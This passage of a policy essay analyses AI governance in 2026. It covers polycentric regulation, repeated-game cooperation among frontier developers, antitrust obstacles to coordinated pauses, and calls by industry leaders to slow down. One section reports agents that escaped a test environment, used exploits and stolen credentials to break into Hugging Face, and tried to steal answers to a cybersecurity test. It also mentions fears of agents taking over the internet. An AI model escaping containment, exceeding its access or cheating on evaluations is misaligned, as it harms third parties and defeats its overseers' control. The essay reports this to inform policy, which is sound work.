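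Rules about whom evaluators may tell also affect whether companies skip controls. Suppose a company saves 10 by skipping a control but loses trust and business if outsiders find out. If there is a 20% chance that they will, skipping the control is profitable unless the loss would exceed 50. If evaluators may publish what they see and the chance rises to 80%, any loss above 12.50 is enough to deter the company. The information rule then partly substitutes for a payoff rule such as a fine.

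A company that admits evaluators can reassure its rivals, but it learns nothing about them by doing so. Going first may still be worthwhile, because being watched burdens a developer much less than stopping development does, provided that the evaluators keep its technical secrets. Mutual assurance would require the other developers to admit evaluators too.

### Many centres of decision

The accord is only one of many arrangements that govern AI, and much of Ostrom's work concerned how such arrangements fit together. That work built on a 1961 article about American cities by her husband, the political scientist Vincent Ostrom, with Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren. A large metropolitan area might contain dozens of towns, counties and water districts. Reformers saw this as chaos and wanted to merge them. The article called such an area polycentric, meaning that it had many formally independent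 centres of decision-making. These centres could still work as a system if they took one another into account by competing, making contracts, cooperating, or turning to a common authority to settle disputes. Researchers would have to find out case by case whether they did.

Elinor Ostrom tested the reformers' view in 1970, when she and her students compared three towns near Indianapolis that had small police departments with similar neighbourhoods that the city's much larger force patrolled. On most measures, residents of the small towns received better service. Later research by her group found that the best size depended on the task, and that some specialised services, such as crime laboratories, did benefit from a larger scale.

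The same is probably true of AI. Testing whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon takes secret knowledge and rare specialists, which suits a national laboratory. A state official can investigate a chatbot that misleads local customers. By the end of 2026, decisions about frontier AI came from at least these centres:

| Centre | Main power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Decide what to train, test and release | Face no penalty under the accord |
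| Outside evaluators | Test models and publish results | Usually need the developer's permission, and cannot stop a release |
| US states | Pass their own laws, such as California's on safety plans and incident reports | Congress can override them |
| White House and agencies | Review models and control chip exports | The review framework is voluntary |
| Congress | Can bind every American developer | Had passed no general law on frontier AI |
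| European Union | Can fine makers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more | Its AI Act exempts much research and testing before release |
| China | Regulates its own developers and the AI services offered to its public | Cannot bind developers in America |

Some of these centres do respond to one another. In July, Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reported that federal officials had improvised regulation twice that summer because they feared cyberattacks, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all wanted outsiders to test frontier models before the public could use them.

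Other governing bodies know too little about one another to adjust. An executive order of 2 June led to a voluntary federal framework for reviewing frontier models, but in September the government still had not published it, so state legislators could not copy it or fill its gaps. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and its allies, urged Trump to release it.

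The federal government has also tried to reduce the number of centres. In December 2025 Trump signed an order against what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime" of differing state laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the conflict goes to the courts or to Congress. Such conflicts are normal in a polycentric system, but the danger for safety is that the federal government might remove the states' rules and put nothing binding in their place.

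Contact is weakest between the United States and China, the states whose race matters most. In early October Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at his summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). A hotline for AI incidents between Washington and Beijing would let each side warn the other about a runaway system, or explain that an apparent attack was an accident. In the IAD framework, the hotline would be an information rule. It could stop a misunderstanding from turning into a conflict, but it would leave both governments free to race. By Vincent Ostrom's standard, the United States and China are independent centres that so far barely form a system.

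### AI run as a commons

Legal scholars had applied the Ostroms' ideas to AI before the events of 2026. Scott Shackelford and Rachel Dockery argued for a polycentric approach in *Governing AI* (2020). The approach is attractive because several authorities can try different rules at once, and people close to a problem can deal with it without waiting for a treaty.

Some writers would go further and create new centres that own or govern parts of AI. Huang and Siddarth, who had warned that AI companies depend on a digital commons, proposed that groups of companies fund independent monitoring and auditing bodies. They also wanted developers to disclose more about their training data and to contribute good data in return. For communities whose data improves a model, they suggested shared ownership.

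Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, is an example of community control of data. In 2018 it collected about 300 hours of speech in ten days from volunteers reading Māori phrases aloud, and used the recordings to build speech recognition. It acts as the data's guardian for the community, and its licence limits what outsiders may do with the data. This satisfies Ostrom's principle of clear boundaries, which text freely available on the internet does not. Volunteers also have more reason to contribute when they trust the guardian of their data.

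Public institutions have built whole models too. In 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model with published weights, training methods and data sources. Such a model gives people an alternative to commercial suppliers and lets researchers examine how it works.

These projects address who owns AI and who benefits from it, but they do less about the race. A community can withhold its recordings from a frontier developer, but the developer has many other sources of data, so the refusal won't slow it much. If a public institution tried to reach the frontier, it would become one more competitor. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues thought a public developer could sometimes improve matters, but to do so it would have to remain cautious when it fell behind, and the governments that paid for it might not let it.

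### When more regulators help

Advocates of polycentric governance point out that one authority may catch what another misses, while critics answer that companies will seek out the weakest authority. Both can be right about the same authorities, depending on how many approvals a developer needs. Suppose three regulators work independently and have a 90%, 60% and 30% chance of recognising a dangerous model. If a developer needs approval from all three, there is a 97% chance that at least one will stop the model. If the developer needs only one approval and may choose where to apply, it will go to the third regulator, and the chance falls to 30%.

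The number of governing centres matters less than whether their authority overlaps. A company that wants customers in both California and Europe has to obey both sets of rules, wherever its headquarters are. It can more easily choose a lenient jurisdiction for work it does before a sale. The incidents behind the accord began in test environments, and a developer could argue that the research exemption in the EU's AI Act covers such tests, even though a model that escapes from one can do harm without going on the market.

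Overlapping regulation also has drawbacks. If each of the three regulators wrongly rejects 10% of safe models, 27% of safe models will fail at least one review. Fragmented rules may also protect large companies from smaller competitors, because large companies can afford the extra lawyers and repeated tests. This partly supports the complaint about differing state laws, although a single strict federal standard would address it as well as a weak one.

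Ostrom acknowledged such problems in a 2009 World Bank paper on climate change, where she defended many simultaneous efforts but warned of free riding, inconsistent policies and leakage, in which polluters respond to a local rule by moving elsewhere. Her longtime colleague Michael McGinnis, with Baldwin and Thiel, went further in *When Is Polycentric Governance Sustainable?* (2020), arguing that polycentric systems tend to develop certain failures from within. Powerful groups can use their resources to influence many centres at once, complexity makes it hard for ordinary citizens to know whom to hold responsible, and the system favours small adjustments over large changes.

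Each of these weaknesses is easy to imagine in AI governance. A frontier developer can send experts to Sacramento, Washington and Brussels, and can provide much of the technical knowledge that officials there rely on. Many regulators are harder to capture than one, but a company may need to capture only the regulator whose approval it uses. The bias towards small adjustments may be the most serious weakness if AI is advancing quickly. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer of 2026.

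The alternative to polycentric governance is a central body. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), by Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp, compared the two using the history of other international institutions. A central organisation would have more political weight, and countries would not have to follow negotiations in many places at once. But such organisations can be slow to create and adapt. They also tend to face a choice between wide membership and strong rules, since rules that every country will accept are often weak. Cihon, Maas and Kemp therefore thought the case for centralising depended on the institution's design, and that a bad central institution could be worse than none. They expected governance to stay fragmented for some time and recommended monitoring whether the separate institutions organised themselves or proved inadequate.

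Governance can also centralise only some decisions. The Montreal Protocol set common limits on CFCs but let each country choose how to meet them. For AI, it makes sense to have many centres working out how to audit a company or handle local harms. But if a single developer could endanger everyone, strict regulators in most places offer little protection when one place that can host a large data centre has no rules. Such dangers would require a common minimum standard that binds the United States and China, the two centres that have made the least progress towards agreeing on one.

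## Repeated interaction and reputation among a few developers

Competitors can punish one another even where no authority can penalise them. For this reason, Ricón expected people who deal with one another repeatedly to cooperate. Game theory gives exact conditions for such cooperation, and AI developers meet some of these conditions better than others.

### How repetition helps

Suppose two developers face the same prisoner's dilemma every quarter. Each gets 3 if both hold back (the reward, *R*) and 1 if both race (the punishment, *P*). A developer that races alone gets 5 (the temptation, *T*), and the other gets 0. If they played only once, both would race. But suppose each follows a rule called grim trigger: hold back until the other races, then race forever.

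A developer tempted to race has to weigh 5 now against a lower income later. Its discount factor, *δ*, is what one unit of next quarter's income is worth to it today. An income of *R* every quarter forever is then worth *R*/(1 − *δ*). Racing brings *T* once and *P* in every later quarter, which is worth *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*). Holding back is at least as good when

*R*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*).

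Multiplying both sides by 1 − *δ* and rearranging gives

*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With these payoffs the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. A developer with a discount factor of 0.9 values holding back at 30 and racing at 14. One with a discount factor of 0.4 values holding back at 5 and racing at about 5.7, so it races.

This arrangement needs no contract or court to enforce it. The threat is believable because a developer whose rival will race forever does best to race too. Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If each developer expects the other to race every quarter, both will race, however much they care about the future.

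### Hidden violations and a final winner

A developer that races in secret collects 5 every quarter until its rival finds out. If that takes *L* quarters, the condition becomes *δ*^*L* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*), so the minimum discount factor is the *L*-th root of the old threshold. A lag of four quarters raises the minimum from 0.5 to about 0.84.

The contest may also end. Suppose that each quarter there is a chance *q* that someone wins for good, after which restraint brings no reward. Future income from cooperation then counts only if the contest is still going, so the effective discount factor falls from *δ* to *δ*(1 − *q*). The table applies this to a developer that discounts future income at 30% a year, which gives a quarterly *δ* of about 0.94.

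| Quarters before a violation comes to light | Discount factor needed | Highest chance of a final win per quarter at which cooperation survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 47% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 24% |
| 4 | 0.84 | 10% |
| 8 | 0.92 | 2% |

Slow detection and the prospect of a final win are therefore much worse together than either alone. The last column is also generous, because its figures rest on the assumption that a cheater is no more likely to win than anyone else.

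The formula is also limited because it assumes that every quarter starts afresh, whereas a developer that cheats for a year in an AI race keeps the lead it has built. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* allows leads to last, and finds that the threat of racing later can still give firms a reason to pace now. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) is less encouraging. Its model of a repeated race departs from the usual results on reciprocity, and it concludes that developers need additional incentives to act safely.

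People respond to what a rival has just done. In the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, each race lasted at least five rounds, after which every further round had a 20% chance of being the last. Seeing the other player choose unsafe development nearly doubled a player's odds of doing the same in the next round. Raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60% to 90% made no significant difference. The finding that players copied their rivals came from an exploratory analysis, after the researchers' original hypotheses had failed, so it needs replicating.

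### Mistakes and extra players

Grim trigger is a poor rule when developers can misread one another. If each developer had a 2% chance per quarter of appearing to defect when it had not, a false alarm would end cooperation between two developers after about six years on average, and among six developers after a little over two.

A shorter punishment would avoid this. With a discount factor of 0.94 and detection after one quarter, two quarters of racing are enough to deter a violation, because the cheater gains 2 in one quarter and then loses 2 in each of the next two. But in an AI race the punishment may be as dangerous as the violation, since two quarters of all-out racing could cause the disaster that the developers were trying to avoid. If a developer expects its rivals to hold back because of this risk, the threat deters it less. A penalty that falls only on the violator, such as the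 loss of customers or chips, would be safer and more credible.

Adding players also increases the temptation to cheat. Suppose *n* companies share a market's profit equally, and one that cheats can take all of it for a single quarter before competition removes the profit. Cooperation can then last only if the discount factor is at least 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.5 for two companies, 0.75 for four and 0.9 for ten. This reason why large groups do worse differs from Olson's, and it applies even when every company can see everything the others do.

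### Tit for tat and reputation

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs that would play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another, with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, was the simplest of the 14 entries and won. It cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with 62 entries, and tit for tat won again. It can never outscore its opponent in a match, but it did well overall because it reached mutual cooperation with so many other programs.

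Tit-for-tat's victory depended on which programs entered and on players seeing every move correctly. Two tit-for-tat players who occasionally make mistakes can spend long periods taking turns to retaliate. Over a long game, their average payoff falls from 3 to 2.25, even if mistakes are rare. Programs that sometimes forgive a defection do better.

Cooperation is harder to explain when everybody knows which round will be the last. Both players defect in that round because there are no later rounds in which defection could be punished. Knowing this, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that a small doubt about the other player can prevent this. Suppose a rival either plays tit for tat or always defects, and *n* rounds remain. Cooperating first lowers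 a player's total payoff by 1 if the rival always defects. If the rival plays tit for tat, cooperating until the last round brings 2*n* − 2 more than always defecting. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile if the chance of tit for tat is above 1/(2*n* − 1), which is a third with two rounds left and about 5% with ten. Kreps and his co-authors added that a selfish rival then has reason to behave like a tit-for-tat player, because a single defection would reveal that it isn't one.

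Players who cooperate only to appear trustworthy stop cooperating near the last round of a repeated game. If AI developers expect a decisive breakthrough at a roughly known date, a good reputation gives the least assurance just before that date, when the systems are most dangerous. A developer that expects competition to continue indefinitely has more reason to protect its reputation.

### Lessons from cartels

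Companies that secretly agree to raise prices face a similar problem, since no court will enforce the agreement. In *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), the economist George Stigler treated collusion as a problem of detecting members who cheat. When one member secretly cuts its price, the others can detect it only from the customers they lose, and they might have lost those customers by chance. He thought collusion worked best against buyers that publish the bids they receive, such as governments, because no member can then hide a price cut.

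Edward Green and Robert Porter modelled this uncertainty in 1984. In their model, firms see only the market price, which may fall because one of them has produced too much or because demand is weak. When it falls far enough, they all compete hard for a fixed period and then return to cooperation. In equilibrium nobody cheats, so weak demand causes every price war. The wars are still necessary, because cheating would be profitable if low prices never triggered one. AI developers could face the same difficulty if a rival's model improved unexpectedly, since the cause might be a hidden training run or a clever idea that broke no rule.

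Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler tested how the number of competitors affects collusion in *Two Are Few and Four Are Many* (2004). In laboratory markets, participants chose how much to produce and could not talk to one another. Pairs sometimes colluded to limit output. Groups of three produced about as much as selfish firms would, and groups of four or five never limited output. When Miguel Fonseca and Normann later let similar groups talk, medium-sized groups gained the most.

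Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow reviewed many studies in 2006 and found that real cartels lasted about five years on average, though many collapsed within one. Cheating sometimes broke them up, but new competitors and changing conditions were bigger problems, and AI developers face both. An agreement among developers would only have to last as long as the danger it addresses, so five years might be enough.

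### How many developers, and what they can see

At the end of 2026 there are three to five frontier developers, depending on how one defines the frontier. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models. SpaceXAI is usually counted as a fourth, and Meta is a possible fifth. In Huck and his co-authors' experiment, cooperation without communication disappeared within this range, so developers would probably have to talk to each other to cooperate.

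The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the American frontier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed that frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. If the American companies stopped improving their models and their followers kept up their pace, a seven-month gap would close in that time. If the Americans continued at half speed, it would take 14 months. Followers that learn partly by copying American models would slow down too, so the gap would take somewhat longer to close.

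How easy a violation is to detect depends on what the developers promised. Rivals can test a new model on the day of its release, so a promise about releases is easy to check. A promise to limit computing power is harder to check, though large data centres are difficult to hide. A promise not to let AI systems automate AI research is the hardest to check, because the same chips can switch between serving customers and running experiments, and only people inside the company would know. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, suggested protecting whistleblowers and giving a third party the right to read documents and interview staff. Evaluators embedded in the company could also check compliance.

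Even imperfect detection can discourage unsafe development if customers care about the result. In one version of the model in *To regulate or not*, a developer caught being unsafe earns nothing in that round because nobody uses its products. If it isn't caught, an unsafe developer that works twice as fast as a safe rival takes two thirds of the market's income, compared with half if both are safe. Leaving aside the cost of safety and the final prize, the unsafe developer earns less on average than it would by being safe once the chance of being caught exceeds one in four. But customers would have to abandon a more capable product, and few people stopped using ChatGPT when OpenAI's agents escaped.

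### The race to the top

Amodei's "race to the top" is a claim about reputation. In his November essay, he wrote that when candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He reported that similar effects sometimes occur with customers and the media, and thought Anthropic's record had vindicated the strategy.

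Suppose a safety practice costs a company 5 and attracts staff worth 8 if its rivals lack it. The first company to adopt it gains 3. Once every company has adopted it, none has an advantage, but a company that dropped it would save 5 and lose 8. This is Alexander's multipolar trap in reverse, because competition keeps the safeguard in place even though companies no longer profit from having it. The incentive disappears when the practice costs more than the staff it attracts are worth, and slowing down could cost far more than 8.

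The best evidence for the claim is the spread of safety frameworks, in which companies state what precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous. Anthropic published one in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. But METR, an evaluation group then called ARC Evals, was promoting the same idea in 2023, so Anthropic cannot take all the credit. Governments also pushed companies to adopt frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish them, and Meta and xAI released theirs shortly before the next summit, in February 2025. California then made frameworks compulsory for large developers. The timing fits Amodei's account for the early frameworks and government pressure for the later ones.

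Companies can also follow one another in lowering safety standards. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models, relaxing some safeguards for the tests. Anthropic found two of OpenAI's models more willing than its own to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models often declined to answer factual questions, while its own models answered more often but made more mistakes. Both companies published unflattering results about themselves, as one would expect in a race to the top. At about the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's commercial access to Claude but kept access open for safety testing. The exercise showed that rivals can inspect each other's models, but it covered finished models and did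 not limit how fast either company developed new ones.

The Frontier Model Forum has a similar record. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. Alaga and Schuett had wanted it to require members to pause when any member's model failed a test for dangerous capabilities. It had adopted no such rule when Amodei called for industry-wide coordination in 2026.

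Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects that his proposals all favour Anthropic, since he wants the government to require what the company already does. But the mechanism Amodei describes works only if the company that goes first benefits, so some advantage for Anthropic is to be expected. The record supports Amodei's account of disclosure, testing and written policies, which are fairly easy for a company to adopt and for outsiders to see, but it contains no case in which competition for reputation led a rival to slow down.

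### When a slowdown looks like a cartel

If reputation is not enough, developers could make an explicit agreement. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that this may be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But they treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, without hearing any justification, and agreements to restrict output are a standard example. A pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

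Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders, but few company lawyers would want to rely on such leniency.

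The legal risk of a coordinated pause depends on its design. Alaga and Schuett described four ways to organise one after a model fails a test, and Felstead assessed how antitrust law would treat them.

| Version | Who enforces the pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself | Public opinion and whistleblowers | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Developers sign a contract | The developers, through penalties | High, because a court may treat it as a restriction of output |
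| Developers each hire the same auditor | The auditor | Lower, but one firm's failed test still halts another's work |
| The law requires a pause | A regulator | Small, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

As Felstead points out, the features that would make a pause hold, such as commitment, verification and penalties, also prove that an agreement exists. Antitrust law tries to deprive cartels of exactly these features. It makes no exception for faster detection and credible punishment, which keep players cooperating in the repeated game.

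Developers have already been sued over an alleged agreement, although they had signed nothing. Amodei published his call for a slowdown on 12 September 2026, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with it the same day. Six days later, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the complaint also cites the employees' statement from July. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for rules.

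Public remarks are weak proof of an agreement, and American law generally allows companies to watch one another and act alike as long as each decides independently. Tit for tat could therefore be lawful even where a contract would not be. But the difference between lawful and unlawful conduct can be small. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, for using a call with stock analysts to tell its only rival on what terms it would stop cutting prices. A developer that announces it will slow down if others do makes a similar offer, though for a much better reason.

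Regulators also have reason to be suspicious of agreements among developers. Suppose four developers each spend 10 on training models, mainly to take customers from one another. If they all agree to spend 5, each saves 5 and keeps its market share, while customers get worse products. An outsider might be unable to tell such a profitable cartel from an honest safety agreement. Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

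### Exemptions, guidance and law

Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson replied that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies as seeking a broad exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao 2026) calls the request a ruse.

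The antitrust obstacle may be partly exaggerated. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin coordinating. The lawyer Evan Miller agreed that companies have more room than the debate suggests, and his *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* lists several existing routes. Sharing a method for preventing misuse is much easier to defend than agreeing to limit the pace of development. But legal uncertainty can discourage even harmless contact. According to an article on Just Security, a law and policy site, company lawyers are not sure enough of the law to let researchers call their counterparts at a rival about a security risk.

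Clearer antitrust guidance would help developers judge which forms of cooperation are legal. The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 (Competitive Enterprise Institute, 2026) and opened an inquiry into the subject in February 2026. The antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed an antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance. Several favoured business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a specific plan. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

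A letter of this kind would not have prevented the September lawsuit, because it does not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. Plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. If a court found that a slowdown had cost each subscriber $24 a year, ten million subscribers could claim $720 million.

Congress could offer firmer protection. In March, Felstead proposed in Lawfare that it create a safe harbour for safety work, perhaps modelled on the existing exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks. A safe harbour would cover warnings and joint research more easily than it would cover a slowdown, which limits what customers can buy. He thinks the cleanest solution for a slowdown is a law requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds, but that this is also the least likely in the near term. Such a law would also deter violations with fines instead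 of the threat to race, and fining a violator doesn't add to the danger.

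## Stopping alone, stopping conditionally and slowing together

By the end of 2026 no federal law required American AI developers to stop at a dangerous threshold, so restraint was largely voluntary. People who argued about stopping often meant different things by it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue by Scott Alexander, one speaker proposes that the United States and China both stop training new models. The other keeps objecting that China would race ahead while America stopped.

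Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, uses the term "capability restraint" for the ability to steer AI development, or hold it back, when safety requires it. A company that stops alone does so whatever its rivals do, so it can act at once, but they may undo the benefit by carrying on. A company that stops conditionally makes its restraint depend on theirs. It can promise to stop when they do, or it can stop first and start again if they don't follow. Either way, it has to find out what they are doing. Companies that slow down together have to agree on how much to slow, check on one another and give every member a reason to stay in the agreement.

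Developers can also make a pause conditional on how dangerous their models are. In Alaga and Schuett's scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause when a model fails. The companies' own safety frameworks began with conditions of this kind and later added conditions about rivals.

### Pledges that came to depend on rivals

Anthropic's first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, whatever other companies did. A year later Anthropic added a footnote saying that it might lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent ones, since Anthropic would then add little to the risk. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether the rest of the field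 adopted them. OpenAI's clause of April 2025 set more conditions. Before relaxing a requirement in response to a rival, OpenAI would confirm that the risk had really changed and announce the change, and it would keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

The reasoning behind these clauses is stronger for some dangers than others. If a criminal can already get help with a weapon from one company's model, a second model giving the same help adds little danger. But if a careless rival has a 20% chance of losing control of its system, a company that becomes equally careless raises the chance that at least one of them loses control to 36%. And if every company has such a clause, one careless release allows all the others to relax their safeguards.

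In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its original commitment. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping alone would not have helped anyone. Version 3 of the policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It provides for delaying development if Anthropic is leading the race and considers the risk of catastrophe significant. This pledge is much weaker than the original, because when several companies are close to the front, each can sincerely believe that another is leading.

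Four months later Anthropic asked for a way to stop together. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* reports that the company wanted developers to be able to verify that rivals around the world had slowed or stopped, so that nobody could secretly use a slowdown to get ahead. Without such a system, it said, a slowdown could let the "least cautious" developers catch up. Anthropic promised to help build one but gave no details. The day before, OpenAI had argued that no single lab or company should decide the pace of AI and that democratic governments had to set the rules.

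### The July breach and the September calls

In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes how two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research system, broke out of a closed test environment and used an unknown software flaw to reach the internet. They then used stolen credentials and further exploits to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their aim was to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible.

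The breach tested a conditional pledge. OpenAI had promised that if a system reached the "critical" level in its safety policy, it would pause development until it had better controls. Several outside experts thought the episode might have reached that level. OpenAI locked the research model away, but at the end of July it had not said whether it agreed. A company that judges for itself whether such a condition has been met can find reasons to say that it hasn't.

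The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed within days. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of the signatories he had talked to wanted the option of a pause, not a pause itself. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement helped create common knowledge. Common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it too, can make a difference in a stag hunt.

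Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff on 11 September that the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading labs, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. Dario Amodei published his call for a slowdown the next day.

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face breach had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He argued that even an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

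His plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it, as some banks do with government supervisors. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress", with government help where the law was an obstacle. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance. The steps could overlap or come in a different order.

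The only step Anthropic committed to taking alone was the first, letting others see what it was doing. It left slowing down for companies and governments to do together.

Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*, Yahoo News). By Berkowitz's count, the four biggest labs took nine hours to endorse a slower pace.

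### Whether anyone slowed down

Musk's three words committed him to nothing, but Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports his view that putting safety first would involve a sacrifice, but a worthwhile one to maintain confidence in American companies. He also said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's stock-market listing. The delay would relieve some of the investor pressure that Martin saw working against a slowdown, though it would not by itself slow the development of any model.

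Companies kept releasing new models. GPT-5.6 was new in July, and OpenAI had reached GPT-6.2 by late November. Anthropic also introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. These releases are weak evidence of bad faith, because the companies may have begun much of the work before September.

METR's estimate of the underlying pace is more informative. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic might have moved even faster without Amodei's essay, but a month after he published it, the company was still moving quickly by earlier standards.

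The best evidence that the calls were more than talk came at the end of November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights from theft, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

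Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, the delay uses up almost half of it. If progress is twice as fast as it used to be, a six-week delay also forgoes as much progress as a twelve-week delay once did. However, Anthropic could keep improving its existing models during the delay. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, noted another sacrifice mentioned in the essay, that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

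So Anthropic did accept a real disadvantage by itself, which counts against the strongest version of the claim that no company can slow down alone. But the delay was short, and it didn't depend on how rivals responded, so it was a poor test of whether they would follow. In the same essay, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he said Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. He proposed a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI can improve itself, and pace frontier development.

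The other companies' agreement is harder to judge because nobody had said how fast a paced frontier should move, and a developer that promises to pace without naming a speed can't be shown to have broken its promise. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained that it is much easier to say one would like to pace the frontier than to defend a particular way of doing it.

### Alexander's case against stopping alone

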